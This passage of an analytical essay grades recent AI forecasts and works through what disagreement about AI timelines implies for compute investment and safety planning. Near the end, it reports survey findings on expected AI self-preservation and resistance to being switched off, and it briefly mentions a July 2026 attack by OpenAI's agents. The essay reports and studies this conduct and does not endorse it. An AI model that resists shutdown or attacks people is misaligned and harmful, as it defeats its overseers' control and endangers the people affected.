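| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

All five forecasts were too low or look certain to be, but some of the misses are less significant than they appear. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, had only 15 problems when LEAP asked about it. The best models had each solved one, so a forecast of 14% meant about two. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five, or 33%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results pointed out that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Even so, the median expert had expected a score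 of 33% at the end of 2030, and a model reached it within weeks.

The forecast for time horizons is more informative, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists could see a clear trend and most chose not to extend it. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The panelists' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, but METR's horizons had recently been doubling about every four. Before the survey closed, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview had nearly reached the panelists' year-end forecast.

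The error on FrontierMath has a similar cause. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who looks at the few points gained while scores are still low will think progress is slow, shortly before scores rise sharply.

Reported revenue depends on accounting, since Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI, on its own lower count, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's was around $65 billion in September. The total of about $115 billion is still well above the superforecasters' $90 billion, but far below the $225 billion that Todd forecast for frontier companies by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though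 he expects it to pick up again.

Panelists seem to have underestimated AI's ability to compete with forecasters, too. The median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, in 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched them already. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that most of the questions settled so far are short-range and have plenty of data, which suits AI.

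### Forecasters who got 2025 right

The 421 readers who answered a forecasting survey from the non-profit AI Digest around the start of 2025 mostly avoided these errors. The table, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, compares their median forecasts for the year with the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
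| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

AI Digest's respondents did very well at forecasting scores on FrontierMath. Several months later, most LEAP panelists expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than AI Digest's respondents had expected at the end of 2025.

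AI Digest's respondents were mostly junior people in AI who followed its newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it after 2030 forecast as well as those who expected it sooner, or very slightly better. Familiarity with the benchmarks probably helped more than optimism did. Many respondents had also seen results for OpenAI's o3, which had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

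The survey's respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting point. Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct starting point and the highest growth rate respondents mentioned, the forecast would have been only about $19 billion.

### Company leaders

Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. According to Anthropic's autumn 2026 securities filing, Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Europa Press (*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026) and other outlets reported the figure.

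On a generous reading, the forecast came true after 18 months, three to six times as long as Amodei expected. Anthropic might have passed 90% some months before September, which would make the delay shorter. But Amodei seemed to be talking about code in general, and such a forecast would come true most easily at a company that makes a coding model and has few obstacles to using it. Most other companies probably have much further to go. The figure also covers only the writing of code, and engineers still decide what to build and check the results.

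In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked Amodei's forecast as a miss. The site had settled five prominent public forecasts about AI, and only one was a hit, an AI gold medal at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. The other three misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

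Musk's forecast clearly failed, and he has since given a later date. Altman's is harder to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year. Customers must have been using it for work, though AI agents outside programming attracted few users. Another grader could reasonably have called Altman's forecast half right.

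Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged that three of the essay's main predictions were on track and that one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

### *AI 2027* after a year and a half

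*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues can use its many specific predictions to estimate how fast AI is progressing compared with the scenario. If something that takes ten months in the scenario takes 13 in reality, progress is at about 77% of the scenario's pace.

In early 2026 the authors put the overall pace at about 65%. They averaged within each category first because seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. Without that step, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The authors had dropped some older predictions and revised how much they thought AI was helping researchers, so the increase doesn't by itself show that progress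 had sped up.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding at the leading company in mid-2027. This is a good record for such an aggressive scenario. Its revenue prediction was even too low, at $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It did badly on politics and public opinion. Its largest quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns. It also predicted that China would merge its AI companies' efforts into a national project, which hadn't happened. Its authors had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they put the real lead at zero to two months.

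When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could code better than the best people, for example, was 2030. With medians that late, they would have expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario, so the lag doesn't show that they were too optimistic by 10% to 30%. They have also underestimated progress, since their August 2026 models made the acceleration that METR reported in November look very unlikely.

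### Investors

Much less is known about investors' accuracy, because few of them publish forecasts of AI capabilities that can be checked. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by an investor, probably has the longest record. Each year it makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

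The report gave no probabilities for its predictions, so its 48% success rate can't show whether its forecasts are calibrated. Getting 33 right would be excellent if each prediction had seemed to have a one-in-four chance when the report made it, but poor if each had seemed nearly certain.

### Testing Todd's conclusion

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He adds that someone would have forecast well by assuming that what the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

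Most of the evidence, including the tournament, the 2022 survey of researchers and LEAP, supports the direction of this conclusion. It is less certain how large the errors were and who made the smallest ones.

Accuracy is hard to judge partly because sources choose different questions. Todd relies mainly on LEAP, which has more questions about benchmarks than most people would choose, while AI Forecast Ledger collects the boldest claims that famous people have made. Bold claims fail more often than median forecasts, so company leaders look much worse in the Ledger than in Todd's article. The choice of forecasters also matters, since AI Digest's respondents made benchmark forecasts for 2025 that were about right on average.

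Todd's own forecasts may also be better than he suggests. He says that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range and that two predicted much slower progress than occurred. LEAP usually asks for a 25th and a 75th percentile, and half of all results should fall outside a calibrated forecaster's range. If those are the ranges Todd means, two misses out of five is about what he should have expected. Both misses were in the same direction, which is better evidence of a bias, but two misses would match in direction half the time by chance.

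The errors also share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so he was too low on several questions at once. A forecaster who misjudged only that could have been wrong about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue. If the faster trend had ended, the same people would all have looked too optimistic, and those who extended it would have done worst. Todd's ranking is therefore based on something closer to one observation than a dozen independent ones.

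### Jobs and growth

Forecasters have mostly been right when they expected little change. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and none has appeared. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, as HRD America reported in December. Amodei's warning of 10% to 20% unemployment could still come true before May 2030, but the rate would have to more than double.

This success takes little skill. Assuming no change works well for unemployment in most years, and it was one of the simple methods that individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat. But it would fail once AI began to affect unemployment. There is already some reason for caution. Axios reported in November that US white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while LEAP's median expert expected it to grow slowly up to 2030. The fall began before AI could do much office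 work, though, so other causes must explain at least part of it.

Forecasters have underestimated some of AI's real-world effects as well as its benchmark scores. They underestimated revenue more than almost anything else, and more work involved AI at the end of 2025 than LEAP's panelists expected. They were closer to right about effects that require whole organisations to change.

### Why 18 months is weak evidence about 2035

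Suppose a reader is evenly split between the view that AGI will probably arrive by 2035 and the view that it is decades away. The reader thinks AI had an 80% chance of beating most forecasts over the past 18 months if the first view is right, and a 50% chance if the second is. AI did beat them, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the first view rises from 50% to about 62%. If the reader treats five successful benchmark forecasts as independent and equally strong evidence, it rises to 91%, but most of that extra confidence is a mistake because the five results share a cause.

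Even the gap between 80% and 50% may exaggerate how much the two views differ about the near future. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. He and Lifland could therefore make similar forecasts for next year's scores and still disagree about 2035, whatever the scores were. This would explain why AI Digest's respondents were about equally accurate whichever date they gave for HLMI.

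Small errors also grow with time. Before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra built an influential model of when transformative AI would arrive. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later review of the model, which found that Cotra had been close on the price of computing power and on companies' willingness to pay for it. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. The difference is a factor of 2.3 after one year, which someone could easily miss among other changes, and about 65 after five years. Cotra's model had many parts, but this one number, which she had said she was least sure of, was enough to make its forecast wrong.

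Over the decades, forecasts have often predicted advances too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The archive collects only failures, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. But these were leading experts, and their main error was about how long advances would take.

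Amodei's forecast about code was late by a similar multiple, but it covered a short period, so the delay was short. Todd's rule of thumb is to allow up to three times as long as the leaders say. Applied in June 2026 to Amodei's forecast of powerful AI by about mid-2028, the rule gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2032. But nobody has shown that it works for periods longer than a year or two, and if AI is now speeding up its own development, estimates based on past delays may be too pessimistic.

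In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario that ran to 2026. *AI 2027* lists what that scenario got right, including models that reason step by step, US controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. This longer record is better evidence than 18 months of accurate forecasts, but people remember Kokotajlo's scenario partly because it did well, and other scenarios from 2021 that did badly have attracted less attention.

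The tournament should eventually be a fairer test, because the Forecasting Research Institute recorded everyone's answers in advance. The tournament's next set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

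## What the disagreement means for investment

An AI company has to order computing power long before it knows how much customers will pay for, so it can't wait to find out whose forecast is right. Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so Anthropic was already deciding how much computing power it would need in 2027.

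Computing power that arrives before it is needed loses value quickly. Servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, made up about 65% of what Google's parent, Alphabet, spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Chips can lose their earning power faster than that. Suppose better chips halve the price of a calculation every two years. A chip that could earn $100 in its first year could earn about $71 in its second and $18 in its sixth, or $299 in all. If demand comes a year late and the chip sits idle until then, its owner loses a third of that total. Selling the chip would not help much, because few people want second-hand chips when demand has fallen short across the industry.

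### A worked example

Suppose a firm has revenue of $50 billion and must order computing power for two years from now, at a cost of 60% of the revenue it expects then. Its revenue would reach $312.5 billion if it grew 2.5-fold a year, and $112.5 billion if it grew 1.5-fold a year. If the firm orders only enough for the slower growth, it can't earn more than $112.5 billion even if demand is higher, because it won't have the capacity to serve more customers.

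| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Order high, for $187.5 billion | Earns $125 billion | Loses $75 billion |
| Order low, for $67.5 billion | Earns $45 billion | Earns $45 billion |

If p is the chance of fast growth, ordering high earns an average of 125p − 75(1 − p) billion dollars. When p is 60%, this equals the $45 billion from ordering low. A manager who gives fast growth a 50% chance expects $25 billion from ordering high, and so should order low. A manager who gives it a 70% chance expects $65 billion and should order high. A difference of 20 percentage points in their forecasts therefore leads one manager to order almost three times as much as the other.

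A real firm faces many possible levels of demand. By the same reasoning, it should keep ordering until the chance of using the next unit falls to 60%. That means planning for the 40th percentile of its own revenue forecast, below the median, even if it isn't especially averse to losses.

At p = 60%, the firm earns $45 billion on average from either order. If it knew in advance which kind of growth was coming, it would earn 0.6 × $125 billion + 0.4 × $45 billion, or $93 billion on average. A forecast that reliably told it which to expect would therefore be worth up to $48 billion.

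The firm can also be right about the technology and still lose money. If revenue stays flat for a year and then grows 2.5 times, it reaches $125 billion in the second year, and the firm loses $62.5 billion on the high order.

### How much Amodei thinks is safe to buy

Amodei makes the same argument with larger numbers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power a year and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. "If you're off by only a year, you destroy yourselves," he told the podcast. He therefore buys much less computing power than his own forecast of AI might seem to justify.

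Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Amodei, found his caution about buying computing power hard to reconcile with his forecast of a "country of geniuses" in one to three years. Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of computing power to run one, and that Amodei's caution suited someone who thought it was ten years away. Amodei disagreed, and said it was hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. His caution makes sense if a company that goes bankrupt gains nothing when its forecast later proves right, but it means outsiders can't work out his forecast from how much computing power Anthropic orders.

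At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to be safe even in the "10th percentile scenario", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He accused some competitors, without naming them, of "YOLOing", or taking reckless risks. He felt "really solid" about the technology but thought a small error in timing could badly hurt some companies even if all the promises made for AI came true.

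Amodei said at the same event that he didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. By September it was running at around $65 billion a year. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. A forecast that is too low also costs money, because customers who can't get enough capacity may go to a competitor.

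AI developers can use spare chips for research, so spare capacity has some value to them. In one of Amodei's simplified examples, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half to train models, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers pay only $75 billion, the company loses $25 billion but has three quarters of its computing power left for research. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI development will value that spare capacity more, and so has another reason to order more computing power.

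### What the companies have committed

The four biggest spenders have raised their plans for 2026 since January. Fitzgerald gives these figures for capex, in billions of dollars:

| | January plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–740 |

The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries from suppliers. The companies have said spending will rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks it will probably reach $1 trillion.

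Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all this out of their profits. Over the past 12 months the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they took in. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

More of the money is therefore borrowed. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler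 Exposure* (2026) describes the calculation.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread. In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion of sales. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer, and anyone who lent to the chipmaker because of those sales is also in trouble.

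The Bank says that AI investment has supported global growth and that the UK financial system has been resilient, and it isn't predicting a crash. It also says that demand for capital to build AI may be raising real interest rates around the world, which makes those rates harder to use as a forecast of growth.

### OpenAI's flat revenue

A company can keep up with the frontier and still miss its revenue forecast, as OpenAI did. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, even though GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the highest score on the ECI.

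OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, while its adjusted losses widened (Dina, 2026). Landymore puts the quarter's operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI has also had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

OpenAI replied that the technology's economic potential is at a very early stage and that its advertising business is growing rapidly. Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and a popular new model could restart growth. But a company that had ordered computing power to match the revenue it hoped for would already have a quarter more computing power than its customers needed.

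### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's prospectus for share buyers gives the fullest public account of how a frontier company handles this uncertainty. In an amended version filed on 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

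Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which moves some of the risk of a wrong forecast from Anthropic to those customers.

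Anthropic tells investors that it expects growth to slow, but recent quarters show how hard it is to predict by how much. Its revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second. Those figures imply that revenue rose nearly 150% between the first quarter and the second, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. At that rate, it would have reached almost $29 billion in the third quarter. Growth of 45% a quarter still more than quadruples revenue in a year, but a firm that had planned for the earlier rate would have bought far too much.

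Anthropic's schedule of payments doesn't seem to depend on Amodei's forecast being right. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the remainder averages about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030. If computing power takes 60% of revenue, as in the worked example, Anthropic would need revenue of about $195 billion a year to cover those payments, or three times its September rate. That is modest compared with the trillions that Amodei expects the industry to earn. However, Anthropic will probably order more, and its suppliers may not have been willing or able to sell it much more so far.

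The prospectus also has over 90 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills considers these risk factors some of the most extreme in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to competitors if it fails at this. On that reading, the buyers were betting on one side of the main dispute about AI's future, even if they had no opinion on it.

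Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. The company had proposed to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. People who bought at the opening price ended the day with a loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The broker Needham set a price target of $150, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

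This reception shows that many investors expect Anthropic to grow, but they don't have to expect AGI. Landymore puts the company's value at the offering at $1.5 trillion. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares, and in five years the market values it at five times its revenue. It would then have to be worth about $2.4 trillion, with revenue of about $480 billion. To reach that from $65 billion, revenue has to multiply by about 1.5 each year, which is the *slow* case in the worked example. Different assumptions would change the answer, but a buyer could think Amodei's forecasts are far too early and still find the price fair. The price also came from the sale of only about 5% of the company.

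### What LEAP's panelists expected

In LEAP's fourth survey, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The rise to 2030 is just under 7% a year, roughly what an investor might hope for from ordinary shares. Value per employee can also rise because a company employs fewer people, so it is an imperfect forecast of share prices.

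The panel's range for 2026 was wide. The median expert gave a 25% chance that value per employee would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. Experts also gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. Superforecasters put the date a year later and the public a year earlier.

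The panel and Amodei were much further apart on data centres. The world's hyperscale data centres, those of 100 megawatts or more, had a total power capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, superforecasters 86 and the public 83. Two months later, Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling that amount every year. At that rate, the industry would build about 300 gigawatts in 2029 alone.

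The two forecasts don't count exactly the same things, since some computing capacity is in smaller data centres and some hyperscale capacity has nothing to do with AI. But if the industry kept building 10 to 15 gigawatts a year from 2026 to 2030, it would add 50 to 75 gigawatts, and the total would be 86 to 111, not counting anything built in 2025. So the experts' median was close to a forecast of no growth in construction. Fitzgerald's $1 trillion for 2027 would be 35% to 39% more than the 2026 plans. This suggests that the panel's forecast was too low, and that tripling every year is too high unless other companies are expanding much faster than these four.

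### Whether spending shows agreement

A company can have good reasons to spend heavily on an outcome that it thinks unlikely. The $720 billion of capex therefore suggests some confidence in AI, but it doesn't show that the companies spending it believe the AI companies' forecasts.

One reason is rivalry. Suppose the firm in the worked example also has an older business, such as a search engine, and would lose $200 billion of its value to competitors if growth were fast and it had too little computing power. Ordering low then loses $155 billion if growth is fast and earns $45 billion if it is slow. Ordering high becomes the better choice once the chance of fast growth passes 30%, instead of 60%, so a hyperscaler that puts the chance at 35% will place the same order as one that puts it at 90%.

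Another reason is that spending can buy an option, which is the right but not the obligation to do something later. For example, a firm might pay $5 billion for land and a power connection. If there is a 10% chance of a boom in which filling the site with chips would earn $100 billion, the option is worth $10 billion on average. Like a venture fund's stake in a start-up, it is worth buying even though it will probably come to nothing. This describes buildings that last for decades fairly well, but not servers, which last six years and make up about two thirds of Alphabet's spending on infrastructure. The options are also hard to call cheap now that several hyperscalers are spending more cash than they take in.

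The companies' orders aren't independent either. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, according to Kahn, so part of what these four companies build depends on Anthropic's forecast of demand. An analyst who treats Anthropic's order and the data centre Amazon builds to fill it as two signs of confidence is counting the same forecast twice.

Executives' statements to shareholders are a little more informative. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's October results presentations. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers want more cloud computing and that AWS, the company's cloud business, could grow by over 40% in each of the next two years. Executives may avoid the word "superintelligence" because it alarms shareholders, but they evidently think they can justify the spending without it.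 The spending is therefore better evidence that they expect demand for AI services than that they expect AGI.

### Justified spending or a bubble

Much of the case for the spending rests on existing demand. In October, Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth because of AI (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, by $3.9 billion on Mowshowitz's reading, and its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. Jassy calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and says that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that customers want the capacity now.

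The amounts needed are large but not absurd. If all four companies divide their capex as Alphabet does, with 65% on equipment that lasts six years and 35% on buildings that last 20, capex of $730 billion depreciates by about $92 billion a year. An 8% return adds $58 billion, so the companies would need about $150 billion a year from that investment, after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of around $115 billion, but the hyperscalers have many other customers, and some of the capex isn't for AI.

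However, that bill covers only one year's spending. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would add over $200 billion a year, so demand has to keep growing quickly for the spending to pay off. Those who see a bubble point to OpenAI, whose losses exceed its revenue and whose growth has stopped for now, and to debts that borrowers must repay even if customers leave. Anthropic's commitments are about 80 times its contracted revenue, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a default on some of them could trigger defaults on others. AI share prices already react to news about revenue. In October, they fell after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had thought (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

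LEAP's panelists divided along similar lines, with some attributing high valuations to a bubble and others expecting AI agents to raise revenue without new staff. The evidence from 2026 favours the second group on demand, which grew faster across the industry than even Amodei had dared to plan for. It is much less reassuring for people who lend to or own any one company. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold its shares, and with the proceeds it could make roughly two years of its committed payments without any revenue, if it had no other costs. OpenAI has to keep raising money to cover its losses. If powerful AI arrives two years later than their leaders expect, Anthropic would probably survive, while OpenAI's survival would depend on whether investors were still willing to fund it.

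## What the disagreement means for safety planning

Safety planners also have to act before they know whose forecast is right, and some of the losses they want to prevent would be permanent. But they don't always have to agree on when advanced AI will arrive, because people whose forecasts differ by decades can reasonably support the same measure if its drawbacks are small compared with the harm it prevents.

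### A rule for acting without an agreed date

Suppose a safety measure costs C and prevents a loss of L if advanced AI arrives early, say before 2030, but achieves nothing if AI arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is p, the measure prevents an average loss of pL, so it is worth funding when p is greater than C/L.

If L is 20, a measure costing 1 is worth taking when the chance is above 5%, and a measure costing 6 is worth taking when it is above 30%. The table shows the average gain or loss that two planners with different forecasts would expect.

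| | Planner who sees a 10% chance | Planner who sees a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Measure costing 1 | Gains 1 | Gains 11 |
| Measure costing 6 | Loses 4 | Gains 6 |

Both planners should pay for the cheap measure even if they still disagree about dates, but they need to settle that disagreement before they can agree on the expensive one.

Real forecasters, such as the median LEAP expert and the AI Futures Project, differ at least as much as these two. Both could easily support a system for reporting AI accidents, but a one-year pause in training larger models is much harder to justify to someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away.

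### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a quarter of the loss, it saves 5 instead of 20. The cheap measure is then worth taking only if the probability is above 20%, so the planner who estimates 10% would reject it. The expensive measure would not be worth taking at any probability.

It also assumes that the measure has no value if AI arrives late. If the measure would still be worth B in that case, it is worth taking when p is greater than (C − B)/(L − B). An expensive measure with a B of 2 is worth taking when p is above 22%, instead of 30%. If B is at least as large as C, the measure is worth taking regardless of when people expect AI to arrive.

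L is also an average, because early AI might do no harm. A 10% chance of losing 200 gives an L of 20. Someone who puts that chance at 1% gets an L of 2, and for them even the cheap measure is worth its cost only if early arrival is more than 50% likely. A planner who gives early arrival a 40% chance but thinks AI is fairly safe should therefore reject a measure that a more worried planner should adopt even at a 10% chance of early arrival.

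The same thing happens when a company pays for the measure and other people would bear most of the loss. A company that would bear a tenth of a loss of 20 also has an L of 2. It can reasonably decide, in its own interest, not to pay for a measure that society should want.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, which would rule out this kind of calculation. The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who makes L large enough can justify almost any measure. But a government that declines to give a probability still has to decide. If it turns down a measure costing 1, it is acting as if the chance were below 5% or L were smaller than 20.

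### Why experts disagree about the risk

Different predictions of when advanced AI will arrive seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics. "P(doom)" means someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

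Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly, and that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and gave safety research higher priority.

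About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated. People who agreed with one statement were more likely to agree with the other, but the correlation was only 0.33, so answers to one account for about 11% of the variation in the other. Five-point scales are imprecise, which lowers correlations, but most of the disagreement about risk would probably remain even if everyone agreed on when AGI will arrive.

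Even so, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought the risks were overstated but that researchers should be concerned anyway. This is consistent with the cost rule, because a small risk can justify cheap precautions.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety. Only 21% of participants knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to preserve itself. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and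 their opinions hardly changed. One short text is a weak test, but the result gives little reason to think that explaining the arguments would bring the two sides together.

The survey is small, and only about 10% of those invited responded. Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The survey dates from January 2025 at the latest, so its respondents answered before the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents.

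### The evidence dilemma

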